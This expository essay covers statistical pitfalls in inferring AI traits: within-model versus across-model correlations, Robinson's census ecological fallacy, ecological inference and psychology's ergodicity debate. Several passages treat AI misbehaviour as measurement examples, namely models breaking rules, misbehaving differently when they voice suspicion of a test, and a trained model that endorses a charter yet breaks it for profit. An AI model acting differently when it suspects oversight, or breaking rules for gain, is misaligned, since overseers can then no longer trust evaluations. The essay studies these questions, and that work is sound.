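# Within-run and across-run correlations when inferring traits of AI systems

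## What is meant by a trait, a run and a model

In an evaluation of an AI system, evaluators give a model a set of tasks, record what it does and score the records. Most evaluations today concern large language models, which produce text and can also run code, browse websites and send messages once a developer connects them to tools. Some scores measure capability, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves. Evaluators interpret others as signs of a trait, such as honesty, caution or a readiness to break rules that stand in the way of the task. Much of the evidence for traits consists of correlations, where more of one behaviour goes with more of another. But the same set of records contains several correlations between the same two behaviours, one for each way of grouping the records, and some can be positive while others are negative.

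In this example with invented numbers, three models each complete three episodes. An episode is one complete interaction of a model with a task, and a step is a single action within it, such as a command or a message. The evaluator counts steps and rule violations.

| Model | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 steps, 3 violations | 20 steps, 4 violations | 30 steps, 5 violations | 20 steps, 4 violations |
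| B | 40 steps, 2 violations | 50 steps, 3 violations | 60 steps, 4 violations | 50 steps, 3 violations |
| C | 70 steps, 1 violation | 80 steps, 2 violations | 90 steps, 3 violations | 80 steps, 2 violations |

Within every model, ten more steps go with one more violation. Across the model averages the relationship reverses, and model C has the longest episodes and the fewest violations. One reader of this table proposes a limit on episode length. Another concludes that models which work longer behave better, and wants to buy model C. Both read the numbers correctly, and both proposals might be sensible. But it would be a mistake to tell the users of model C to let it run longer because models with longer episodes have fewer violations.

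*Ecological fallacy* (Hamaker and Hoekstra, 2025) gives an example about typing. In a sample of typists, the faster ones make fewer errors, yet any one typist makes more errors when typing faster. Someone who advises a typist to speed up to avoid mistakes has committed the ecological fallacy, which means inferring a relation among individuals, or within one of them, from a relation among group averages.

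### Variance, correlation and confounding

Variance measures spread. It is the average squared distance of the values from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The violations of model A (3, 4 and 5) have a variance of about 0.67, and so do those of each of the other two models. The three model averages (4, 3 and 2) also have a variance of 0.67. All nine episodes together have a variance of 1.33, which is the sum of the variance within each model and the variance of the averages. Psychologists do the same calculation for people instead of models, but Schuurman (2025) warns in *Types of variation* that they use "between-person variance" for several quantities.

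The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. When the groups are models, the ICC is 0.5 for violations and 0.9 for steps. Readers need to know the grouping to interpret an ICC, because grouping the same episodes by task would give a different value.

A correlation compares deviations from a mean on one measure with deviations from a mean on the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. The result depends on which mean is used. *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation* (Hamaker and Hoekstra, 2025) shows this by comparing a single observation first with the person's own average and then with the group's. Model C's first episode, with 70 steps and 1 violation, can be compared in the same way. It is low in violations by either comparison, but it is short relative to model C's own averages, which pushes the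 correlation up, and long relative to the averages of all nine episodes (50 steps, 3 violations), which pushes the correlation down. In the table, the within-model correlation is 1, the across-model correlation of the three averages is −1, and the pooled correlation, which ignores which model produced each episode, is about −0.45. The pooled correlation mixes the other two in proportions that depend on how much of the variance is within models and how much is across them.

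None of these numbers establishes a cause. Two measures can be correlated because a third factor, called a confounder, influences both, and the likely confounders differ by level. Within one model, the most likely confounder is task difficulty, since a hard task takes more steps and also offers more occasions to cut a corner. The model's developer can't be a confounder there because it is the same in every episode. Across models that all face the same tasks, task difficulty can't explain the correlation, but differences between developers might. For example, a developer with a large budget may train its models both to persist for longer and to obey rules more strictly.

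### The levels at which behaviour varies

Episodes and models are only two of the levels at which behaviour can vary.

| Level | What differs between two units | Where each unit belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Step | the action at one moment | one episode |
| Episode | random choices while the model writes | one model with one prompt |
| Prompt | the wording of the task | one scenario |
| Scenario | the situation: goal, tools, rules, temptation | one evaluation |
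| Checkpoint | the amount of training so far | one training run |
| Training seed | the starting weights or the order of the data | one training recipe |
| Model | size, data and method | one developer |
| Developer | staff, budget, safety policy | the industry |

Levels are nested when each lower unit belongs to exactly one higher unit, as steps belong to an episode. They are crossed when every unit of one kind is paired with every unit of another, as when all models answer all prompts. Real evaluations usually mix both. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which measures how similar language models' answers are, 23 models each answered 390 prompts 50 times. Models and prompts are crossed, the 50 answers are nested within each model-prompt pair, and the prompts are nested within 13 languages. This gives nearly 450,000 answers, but the statistical tests use the prompt as their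 unit, and a model's 50 answers to each prompt are reduced to one number, their average similarity.

A multilevel model is a regression that estimates variation and relations separately at each level of nested data. Coppock, Dubois and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, built a family of these models, HiBayES, because advanced evaluations often have a nested structure. But even a good regression can't make up for data that the study didn't collect. *DEPART* (2026) analyses 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, with one score for each combination. It estimates how much better than expected a given model does in a given language, but it leaves out the three-way interaction between model, benchmark and language, because a single score per combination isn't enough to separate a real effect from noise.

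When outsiders compare models, each "model" is normally one checkpoint from one training run that a developer chose to release. Two released models therefore differ in developer, recipe, training seed and checkpoint all at once. One name can also cover several versions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites measurements in which GPT-4's performance changed substantially on several tasks between its March and June 2023 versions. For the purpose of inferring traits, a model is one fixed set of trained weights, and its instructions and settings are part of the situation.

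### Two kinds of run, two kinds of seed

"Run" causes a good deal of confusion. Here it means one episode. A training run is a different and far more expensive thing, one complete training of a model from a given starting point. (Usage varies: for Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a run can also be one pass through a whole set of questions.)

A seed is a number that fixes random choices, either in sampling or in training. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and software draws from them. The sampling seed fixes those draws, so the same model produces a different episode when this seed changes. The training seed fixes random choices made during training. Using the same recipe with a different training seed produces a different model, with different weights.

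Few outsiders can afford to measure how much the training seed matters. To do so, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models of a billion parameters each, ten that differed only in their random starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data. They also looked at checkpoints of a single training run. Over the last 30 checkpoints, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points, even though the training recipe did not change.

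### A trait as a conditional property

Glass is fragile even while nobody is hitting it. To call it fragile is to state what it would do if struck, and a trait of a model has the same form. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in a stated range of situations. Write $p_m(s)$ for the probability that model $m$ shows the behaviour in situation $s$. The disposition is the whole pattern of these probabilities over the stated range. An evaluation usually reports a single average of them,

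$$R_m = \sum_s w(s)\,p_m(s),$$

where $w(s)$ is the share of the test that situation $s$ takes up. Change the mix of situations and the rate changes, with the model exactly as it was.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, raise this objection to most existing measures of propensity, their word for a systematic tendency. In one of their examples, a system biased towards red must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias is enough to cause a mistake, but if the blue pot holds $200, it takes a strong bias. A bias equivalent to an extra $20 in the red pot would give an error rate of 100% on a test made up of the first item and 0% on a test made up of the second.

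Their remedy is to locate the propensity, $\theta$, on a scale and to give each task an interval $[b_l, b_u]$ of propensities that lead to success:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta-b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u-\theta)).$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, $a$ sets how sharp the edges of the interval are, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Success is likely inside the interval and unlikely on either side. If the intervals are right, the estimate of $\theta$ no longer depends on the mix of tasks, and estimates from one benchmark did predict behaviour on tasks held out from it. However, the experiments deliberately raised and lowered the models' propensities, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which extends the method, does so with system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Since $\theta$ changes with the instructions,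 it is a trait of the model under those instructions rather than of the model alone.

Variation in behaviour is not by itself evidence against a trait. A talkative person, for example, is quiet at funerals. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) notes that most of the variation in people's trait-related behaviour occurs within a person from moment to moment. One school of psychology defines a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable level.

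Choosing the wrong range of situations is the more serious danger. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that outputs under sampled conditions don't uniquely identify the disposition behind them, since two systems can match throughout an evaluation and differ only under sustained pressure that the evaluator later lifts. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about dispatchers who assign ships by a charter of rules, then on 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second model, trained the same way except that 2% of the examples favoured profit over the charter, followed the charter 13% of the time. In chat, both models knew the charter about equally well and professed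 a preference for rules over profit at similar rates. Endorsing the charter when asked is a different disposition from following it when doing so reduces profit, and a test of the former would have missed the difference between the models.

### Five claims and the variation each one needs

Evaluators use the word "trait" in support of at least five kinds of claim.

1. *This model breaks a rule in 4% of episodes.* A claim about one model's average rate needs repeated episodes and, in most cases, many prompts. Wang splits the variance of a score accordingly, into variation between questions and variation between repeated answers to the same question. If the listed questions are all that anyone cares about, only the repeated answers matter. Otherwise the choice of questions adds error that no amount of repetition removes. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another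 gets 52, and both always give the same answers. The difference still means little, because another equally good set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about 5.

2. *It will break rules in situations nobody has tested.* Here the evidence must vary over scenarios, and the relevant sample size is the number of scenarios. Paraphrases of one scenario add little. The direct check is to predict conduct in scenarios that played no part in forming the estimate.

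3. *It breaks rules more often than its competitors.* A rank needs differences between models that are large next to the noise in each model's average (the reliability of the averages). Giving every model the same questions helps a great deal, because hard questions then hurt all of them. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points to pass the usual test of significance if the analysis ignores the shared questions and uses one answer to each. Comparing question by question and averaging over repeated answers brings that down to between 2 and 4 points.

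4. *Long episodes lead this model to break rules.* A claim that one behaviour leads to another inside a model needs both to vary within that model. No number of other models can substitute for this, as the typists show. Within-model correlation is only a start, because of confounders such as task difficulty. A better design assigns step limits at random on the same tasks and sees whether violations follow. Lin asks for more still when the claim concerns the mechanism inside the network: researchers should disable or alter the supposed mechanism and check that the behaviour changes.

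5. *This training method makes models obey rules.* The thing that must vary is training. The minimum is one training run with the method and one without, and since training seeds also change the outcome, one of each is thin evidence for a small effect. Baines and colleagues included control models trained on unrelated text, and found the same sensitivity to conflicting examples in models of three sizes. Heineman and colleagues offer a possible economy. Benchmarks whose scores jumped about over the final checkpoints of one training run also tended to be those whose scores depended on the training seed, so the cheap measurement may stand in for the expensive one. They tested knowledge, mathematics and code, and it would be rash to assume that rule-breaking follows suit.

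### Ten thousand episodes of one model

Episodes are much easier to produce than models, so evaluators often have an enormous number of episodes from only a handful of models. Suppose one model breaks a rule in 5% of 10,000 episodes. If each episode used a new prompt, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate) would be about 0.2 percentage points. If the episodes were instead 100 repetitions of 100 prompts, and the rate varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be about 1 point. Further repetitions of the same prompts would barely reduce it.

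*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme case. If two models are set to give the same answer every time, repeating a test that compares them adds no information. But if an analyst counts the repetitions as independent, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) shrinks towards zero. Some researchers guard against this by grouping related answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, which reduces 195 rows of one measurement to 75 units.

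More prompts fix that problem, but they do not add more models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) concedes that repeated answers in fresh conversations may well be independent draws from one model's range of outputs. But the answers share the same weights and training history, so they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. Lin compares this to one participant reading 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations of a single reader. Treating them as 40 readers is pseudoreplication. For claims about models in general, he would regard results from fewer than five models as essentially descriptive, and he suggests 20 or more for stable estimates of how models vary.

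A single model can be the right thing to study, for example when a company is about to deploy it to millions of users. In that case, 10,000 well-chosen episodes may show how often the model breaks rules, how it behaves in new scenarios and what causes that behavior. Those episodes can't show whether a second training run of the same recipe would have turned out the same, or whether models with longer episodes tend to break fewer rules. Even the perfect across-model correlation of −1 in the invented table is weak evidence that they do. With only three models and two unrelated, normally distributed measures, a correlation stronger than 0.95 in either direction turns up about one time in five.

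## Literacy in the 1930 US census: what group averages cannot show

The best-known warning against inferring facts about individuals from group averages concerns literacy. In the first half of the twentieth century, sociologists often studied crime, voting and birth rates by correlating percentages for cities, counties or states, because they had no records of individual people. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson (1950) pointed out that these researchers were interested in the individuals, and asked whether a correlation across places could substitute for one across people. He used the 1930 US census to calculate both.

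Robinson called a correlation between group percentages "ecological", referring to the surroundings people live in. His data covered 97 million people aged ten and over. About 16% of Black people were illiterate, compared with 3% of white people. Among people born abroad the figure was 10%, compared with 3% of those born in the United States.

| Illiteracy correlated with | Persons | 48 states | 9 census divisions |
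|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Census divisions are large regions, such as New England. For race the sign is the same at every level, but the correlation across divisions is more than four times the correlation across persons. For birth abroad the sign changes. Anyone who had only the state percentages might have concluded that immigrants were better readers than natives, when in fact they were three times as likely to be illiterate. (Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues reported in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong figures for the states, and that −0.526 should be −0.46. The sign stays negative.)

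### How grouping reversed the sign

A state's illiteracy rate is a weighted average of the rates of the people in it. Write $X_g$ for the share of state $g$'s people who were born abroad, $F_g$ for the illiteracy rate among them and $N_g$ for the rate among natives. The rate for the whole state is then

$$Y_g = X_g F_g + (1-X_g)N_g.$$

Two states with invented numbers are enough to produce the reversal.

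| | Born abroad | Illiteracy among immigrants | Illiteracy among natives | Illiteracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State P | 5% | 12% | 8% | 8.2% |
| State Q | 25% | 10% | 2% | 4.0% |

In both states immigrants are more often illiterate than natives. In State Q they raise the overall illiteracy rate to 4%, from 2% among natives alone. But State Q has less illiteracy than State P, because three quarters of its people are natives, nearly all of whom can read. Someone who sees only the columns for "born abroad" and "illiteracy overall" may wrongly attribute the natives' literacy to immigrants. The usual explanation of the real figures, given on the blog Healthcare Economist, is that immigrants moved to rich, growing states, where natives were also more literate.

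Robinson's own argument is arithmetical. He gives an equation that links the three correlations, and it is easiest to read when rearranged and written with intraclass correlations:

$$r = \sqrt{I_X I_Y}\;r_e + \sqrt{(1-I_X)(1-I_Y)}\;r_w.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation over all individuals, $r_e$ is the correlation of the group averages (weighted by group size), $r_w$ is the average correlation within groups, and $I_X$ and $I_Y$ are the intraclass correlations of the two measures. For the invented table of three models and nine episodes, where the intraclass correlations are 0.9 and 0.5, the equation gives −0.67 + 0.22 = −0.45, which matches the pooled correlation.

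For the foreign-born, $r$ is positive and $r_e$ is negative, so the within-division part of the sum must be larger than 0.118, and $r_w$ must be larger still. Foreign birth and illiteracy were therefore more strongly correlated within the average division than in the country as a whole. Robinson argues that individual and ecological correlations are almost never equal, partly on the ground that correlations within groups are never larger than those in the whole population. His own figures for immigrants are a counterexample to that premise. His warning still holds, because it requires only that individual and ecological correlations can differ, and in his data they do.

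The equation also helps explain why the figures for race grew so much. In 1930, race was a poor guide to whether a person could read, because most Black people could and most illiterate people were white. Averages over millions of people remove individual variation and leave the differences between regions, which were large. Robinson prints full counts for four divisions: New England, the Middle Atlantic, the East North Central and the Pacific. About 4% of Black residents there were illiterate. Subtracting these counts from the national totals gives 19% for the other five divisions, which include the whole South. The white rate was just under 3% in both sets. So most Black people lived in the regions where Black people were least likely to have learned to read, and the correlation across divisions reflects both facts.

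Merging the 48 states into nine divisions averages out still more local variation, which moved both of Robinson's correlations further from zero. The size of an ecological correlation therefore depends partly on where the boundaries are drawn.

### The fallacy and its relatives

*Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) traces the problem to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, who warned in 1939, before Robinson, against assuming that correlations found for groups also hold for their members. The name "ecological fallacy" apparently came after both, from a 1958 paper by the sociologist Hanan Selvin on Émile Durkheim's study of suicide. Durkheim had found more suicides in the Prussian provinces with more Protestants, but this doesn't show that Protestants were more prone to suicide. According to Lancaster University's *Methods for Spatially Aggregated Data*, suicide among non-Protestants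 was highest in the most Protestant provinces, and this seems to account for the pattern.

Simpson's paradox is a related reversal in which the units stay the same. Two measures show one relation when an analyst pools all individuals, and the opposite relation (or none) when the analyst splits the same individuals into groups. The nine invented episodes show this reversal, but Robinson's data on immigrants do not, because the correlation was positive both in the pooled data and, on average, within divisions. Only the correlation between division averages was negative. Kurz calls the ecological fallacy something of a special case of Simpson's paradox. That description fits his simulated typists, whose speed and errors he measures many times each, but not the census. The ecological fallacy is also a mistake in interpreting data, whereas Simpson's paradox is a pattern in the data.

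The opposite mistake, sometimes called the atomistic fallacy, is to infer a relation among groups from a relation among individuals. In the 2004 US presidential election, George W. Bush won 62% of voters with incomes above $200,000 and 36% of those with incomes of $15,000 or less. But he did better in poor states than in rich ones. He won the fifteen poorest states, and John Kerry won nine of the eleven richest.

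### Recovering individuals from totals

Robinson advised researchers to stop using ecological correlations as substitutes for individual ones. Many can't follow this advice because nobody has the individual records. For example, US courts that apply the Voting Rights Act need to know whether Black and white citizens vote differently, but ballots are secret. Ecological inference is the attempt to recover such individual-level relations from group totals.

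King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, illustrates this difficulty with an example based on a 1919 study of women's votes in Oregon. Imagine two precincts of 100 voters each. In the first, 40 voters are women and 40 oppose a proposal. In the second, both numbers are 60. These totals fit two very different explanations. Every woman and no man could have opposed the proposal, as the higher opposition in the precinct with more women suggests. Equally, 80% of all the men and 20% of all the women could have opposed it. In that case, the opponents were 40 men in each precinct and 20 women in the second.

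In 1953 Duncan and Davis proposed the method of bounds, which finds the range of values consistent with the group totals. If a fraction $a$ of a group has one feature and a fraction $b$ has another, the fraction with both must lie between $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ and $\min(a,b)$. The method requires no assumptions about behaviour, but the range is often wide. *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (Freedman, Klein and colleagues, 1998) describes a precinct with 500 registered voters, 100 of them Hispanic, in which a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes. Anything from none to all of those votes could have come from Hispanic voters, so the candidate's support among them lies between 0 and 90%. The bounds are narrow only where a precinct is nearly all of one group or votes nearly unanimously.

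**Goodman's regression.** Also in 1953, Goodman proposed a method that gives a single estimate instead of a range. It assumes that each group behaves the same way in every precinct, whatever the precinct's make-up (the constancy assumption). The equation for $Y_g$ above then has the same $F$ and $N$ everywhere, so it describes a straight line. The analyst plots the outcome against the group's share of the population, fits the line and extends it to an imaginary precinct where that share is 100%. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, show that the method also works when behaviour varies from place to place, provided the variation is unrelated to the group's share or to the number of people there.

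States P and Q violate even the weaker condition, because natives are more literate where there are more immigrants. On the line through the two states, illiteracy falls by 4.2 points as the immigrant share rises by 20 points, reaching about −12% in a state made up entirely of immigrants. Real applications have also produced impossible estimates. King mentions an estimate that −4% of foreign-born Americans were illiterate. He was also a consultant in a 1994 federal case in Ohio in which an expert witness reported that 109.63% of Black voters in one district had voted for the Democrat. Of that witness's 23 estimates, 13 were above 100%. The Supreme Court had earlier accepted the method as appropriate for such cases.

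Readers can at least tell that an impossible number is wrong. Kuriwaki and McCartan give an example where the line merely slopes the wrong way, from the segregationist George Wallace's 1968 presidential campaign. South Carolina counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes, which correctly suggests that Black voters did not support him, but in North Carolina such counties gave him more. An academic survey put his support among Black voters in the former Confederate states at 0.3%, so the extra votes must have come from white voters, who backed him more strongly where more Black people lived.

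One remedy is to compare only counties that are alike in other respects, as in any study with a confounder. Kuriwaki and McCartan consider adjusting for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. Among counties with a similar history of slavery, it is more plausible that white support for Wallace was unrelated to the number of Black residents. But that history predicts the 1968 Black population so well that the adjustment would leave very little variation in it to analyze.

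King's method combines the bounds with the regression. A precinct's totals rule out most pairs of rates for its two groups, and the pairs that remain lie on a line. King assumes that the true pairs of all precincts come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100%. He estimates this distribution from all the precincts and uses it to judge which points on each precinct's line are most likely. The method can't give impossible answers, and it includes estimates of uncertainty. King compared its results with known answers more than 16,000 times and concluded that it works in practice, though he grants that no method will be accurate in every case.

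Freedman and colleagues disagreed. On their test data, King's results were far from the truth and no better than Goodman's. The most accurate method was the crude "neighborhood model", which assumes that ethnicity makes no difference to voting within a precinct. In their example, where Hispanic voters are a fifth of the precinct, it would credit them with 18 of the 90 votes. The diagnostic checks in King's method, meant to reveal when its assumptions fail, did not separate the good estimates from the bad. King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, welcomed the scrutiny but complained of misrepresentation. In their *Rejoinder to King*, Freedman and colleagues held to their main point, that group totals generally do not contain the information needed to determine how subgroups behave.

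Wakefield (2004), in *Ecological inference for 2 × 2 tables (with discussion)*, explains that point by counting unknowns. Each precinct has two unknown fractions but supplies only one observed outcome. More precincts don't help by themselves, because each one adds two more unknowns. Researchers have to add something else, such as a prior (an assumption about the likely values, made before seeing the data), and Wakefield finds that the answer can depend heavily on the prior even when the rest of the model is correct. Elff, Gschwend and Johnston (2008), in *Ignoramus Ignorabimus*, add that researchers can't test these assumptions because they lack the individual data they would need, which is also why they had to make the assumptions.

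The critics seem to be right in principle, and later evidence mostly supports them in practice. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts that satisfied the constancy assumption, and both Goodman's regression and King's method came within half a percentage point of the truth. When they added one unusual precinct, Goodman's estimate was wrong by more than 40 points, and King's was not much better. On real election data with known answers, every method they tried tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups vote. Wakefield's remedy of adding some individual data is more promising. He finds that even a survey can be highly informative, particularly one of the minority group in each area.

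### Two rates in an AI report

Evaluators of AI systems have the transcripts, so they are in a much better position than election analysts, who see only precinct totals. But if a report gives only overall rates, its readers have the same limitation as those analysts.

Suppose a report covers 1,000 transcripts. The model says it suspects a test in 40% of them, and misbehaves in 30%. Readers will want to know whether misbehaviour is more common when the model is suspicious. By the method of bounds, the overlap can be anything from 0 to 30% of all transcripts. The misbehaviour rate is then between 0 and 75% among the 400 suspicious transcripts, and between 0 and 50% among the other 600. Every case of misbehaviour falls in one group or the other, so a higher rate in one means a lower rate in the other. If the overlap is zero, the rates are 0 in the suspicious group and 50% in the other, and the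 correlation between suspicion and misbehaviour is −0.53. If the overlap is 30%, the rates are 75% and 0, and the correlation is 0.80. If the overlap is 12%, both rates are 30% and the correlation is zero.

If the model misbehaves only when it voices no suspicion, the overall rate of 30% may well be too low to predict its conduct in real use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. If it misbehaves only when it is suspicious, it may be treating the situation as fiction, and 30% may be too high. Someone with a theory about test awareness could find support for either pattern in the same two percentages. Comparing the two rates across several models wouldn't show which pattern holds either, because that is Goodman's regression with models in place of precincts, and there is little reason to expect different models to satisfy its constancy assumption.

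The evaluators can settle it by publishing a two-by-two table, for example this one.

| | Misbehaves | Does not misbehave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices suspicion | 70 | 330 | 400 |
| Voices no suspicion | 230 | 370 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Misbehaviour occurs in 17.5% of the suspicious transcripts and 38% of the others. Readers no longer need bounds or a constancy assumption. The report would have to add only one number, the 70 in the top left corner, because that number and the totals determine the other three cells. If scoring every transcript for both behaviours is impractical, the report could use a sample, as Wakefield's surveys did. Checking 100 randomly chosen suspicious transcripts for misbehaviour would replace the range of 0 to 75% with an estimate accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

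One table may still not be enough if the test mixes scenarios. Suppose half of the 1,000 transcripts come from an artificial-looking scenario and half from a realistic one.

| | Misbehaviour when suspicious | Misbehaviour otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenario | 40 of 350 (11%) | 10 of 150 (7%) |
| Realistic scenario | 30 of 50 (60%) | 220 of 450 (49%) |
| Both together | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 230 of 600 (38%) |

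Within each scenario, the suspicious transcripts contain more misbehaviour than the others, but when the two scenarios are combined, they contain less. This is another case of Simpson's paradox. The comparison reverses because the artificial scenario produces much suspicion and little misbehaviour. An evaluator who wants to use voiced suspicion as a warning sign within a scenario would draw the wrong conclusion from the combined table, and needs a separate table for each scenario.

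## People measured many times: correlations within a person and between persons

Robinson had one record for each person, so he could compare correlations across people with correlations across states but could not follow anyone over time. Psychologists follow people over time by asking them the same questions dozens of times. The resulting data are structured like those from an AI evaluation in which several models each complete many episodes, and psychologists have argued for years about what such data can show.

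### Six studies with repeated measurements

*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) reanalysed six datasets from the United States and the Netherlands with repeated measurements of each person. In one, 78 people, 43 of whom had depression or an anxiety disorder, received a text message four times a day for 30 days and rated feelings such as worry and fear from 0 to 100. Another contains about 925 heart measurements from each of 69 people. The other four are mood diaries kept by people with personality disorders, depressed patients about to start a drug trial, participants in a trial of mindfulness therapy, and Dutch volunteers.

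The answers can be arranged in a grid with one column per person and one row per occasion. Each column gives a correlation within one person over time, and each row gives a correlation between persons on one occasion. Fisher and colleagues calculated both kinds and compared the two sets of correlations. Most of their samples had about as many occasions as persons. Each cell in the table gives the average correlation in a set, followed by the standard deviation of the correlations in that set.

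| Sample | Measures | Within persons | Between persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, depressed and healthy people | Depressed mood, loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Same people | Depressed mood, worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Same people | Fear, avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| Heart study | Heart rate, its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
| Personality disorders | Positive mood, negative mood | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
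| Drug trial | Positive mood, negative mood | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| Mindfulness trial | Positive mood, negative mood | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| Dutch volunteers | Same, calm moods | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| Dutch volunteers | Same, excited moods | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

By the researchers' count, the averages agreed for four of the nine pairs and disagreed for five. The correlation between depressed mood and worry was 0.71 between persons but averaged 0.40 within them, with individuals' correlations ranging from −0.11 to 0.89. Some psychologists have argued from the strong correlation between persons that depression and generalised anxiety belong in one class of disorders. Treatments for phobias are likewise based on the assumption that a patient who stops avoiding the feared thing will become less afraid, but for some people in the sample, fear and avoidance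 were unrelated over time.

Each correlation between persons uses one answer per person, so it mixes lasting differences between people with each person's mood at the time. It therefore resembles the pooled correlation of the nine invented episodes more than the correlation of the three model averages.

Fisher and colleagues mainly emphasized that the within-person correlations were more spread out than the between-person ones, with a standard deviation 2.1 to 4 times as large. (The abstract calls this a ratio of variances, but the figures are ratios of standard deviations.) They concluded that group results describe individuals much less accurately than the literature suggests.

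### A dispute over the spread

Ellen Hamaker and Oisín Ryan objected in a 2019 letter, *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences*. Correlations between persons vary from one occasion to the next mainly because of sampling error, which shrinks as a study recruits more people. Within-person correlations vary partly because of sampling error and partly because people differ, and collecting more data does not remove the variation due to differences between people.

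A rough calculation supports them. For two normally distributed measures with correlation $r$, an estimate from $n$ people has a standard error of about $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n-1}$. With $r = 0.75$ and 78 people, the standard error is 0.05, compared with an observed spread of 0.07 for depressed mood and loss of pleasure. Over all nine rows of the table, sampling error alone would produce spreads between 0.05 and 0.12, and the observed spreads are between 0.07 and 0.11. If the first study had recruited 7,800 people instead of 78, the spread between occasions would probably have been about a tenth as large and the ratio about ten times as high, even if people's moods worked in the same way.

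For single measures the paper reports larger ratios, up to 13. Depressed mood has a standard deviation of 22 points in the individual data and 2.8 in the group data. But the average of 78 scores with a standard deviation of 22 would itself have a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the 2.8 looks like the standard error of a group average.

In *REPLY TO HAMAKER AND RYAN*, Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia described the spread between occasions as temporal instability within the sample. Some of the spread may be instability, but sampling error is enough to explain most of it.

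The amount of data the researchers collected gives them a better defence. Suppose everyone had the same underlying correlation of 0.5. With 78 people and 130 observations each, as in the first sample, sampling error would make the within-person correlations vary by about 0.07 and the between-person ones by about 0.09, a ratio below 1. The actual ratio in that sample averaged 2.7, and it was still 2.5 after the researchers removed the carry-over from each observation to the next. So people differ in how their feelings go together, although the ratio is a poor measure of how much. A better measure is the spread of the within-person correlations after subtracting sampling error. For depressed mood and loss of pleasure, this is $\sqrt{0.23^2-0.07^2}\approx 0.22$, almost all of the observed spread.

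The same mistake is possible when comparing models prompt by prompt. With 20 models and two unrelated measures, the across-model correlation would vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about 0.23, even if the prompts made no difference.

### When one level can stand in for another

A process is ergodic if following one individual for a long time gives the same statistics as observing many individuals once. The concept comes from thermodynamics, and the psychologist Peter Molenaar used it to criticise his field's reliance on large samples measured once or a few times. Ergodicity has two conditions:

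1. *Homogeneity.* All individuals follow the same process, with the same means, variances and correlations.
2. *Stationarity.* These properties stay the same over time.

Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give examples of how easily a process can fail to be stationary or homogeneous. Students learning calculus are probably more frustrated at the start than later, so their frustration is not stationary. In an imaginary diary study, a drink reduces everyone's anxiety by the same amount, but in a survey of many people on one evening, those who have drunk more are more anxious. The participants respond identically to alcohol but differ in their average levels of drinking and anxiety, and that difference alone violates homogeneity.

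Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings generalise to individuals only if the process is ergodic. In another letter from 2019, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried replied that this condition is too strict. They argued that an inference from group to individual can be sound once researchers have accounted for how people differ or change, which Adolf and Fried call conditional equivalence. In the drinking example, it is enough to subtract each person's own averages, and the same relation then appears in everyone. Random assignment can also make the inference sound. Doctors can learn something about patients from a drug trial, even though patients differ in many ways, because chance spreads those differences over both arms of the trial.

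Adofl and Fried are right about the logic, and it matters for AI, where requiring full ergodicity would rule out nearly every comparison of models. But they also say that a trial reveals the effect within the average person, and only if effects are stable over time. A drug that helps the average patient may still harm some patients. It is also unsafe to assume that within-person and between-person associations roughly agree. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues analysed brain scans and behaviour from over 4,000 people and found that associations between brain activity and behaviour reversed from one level to the other.

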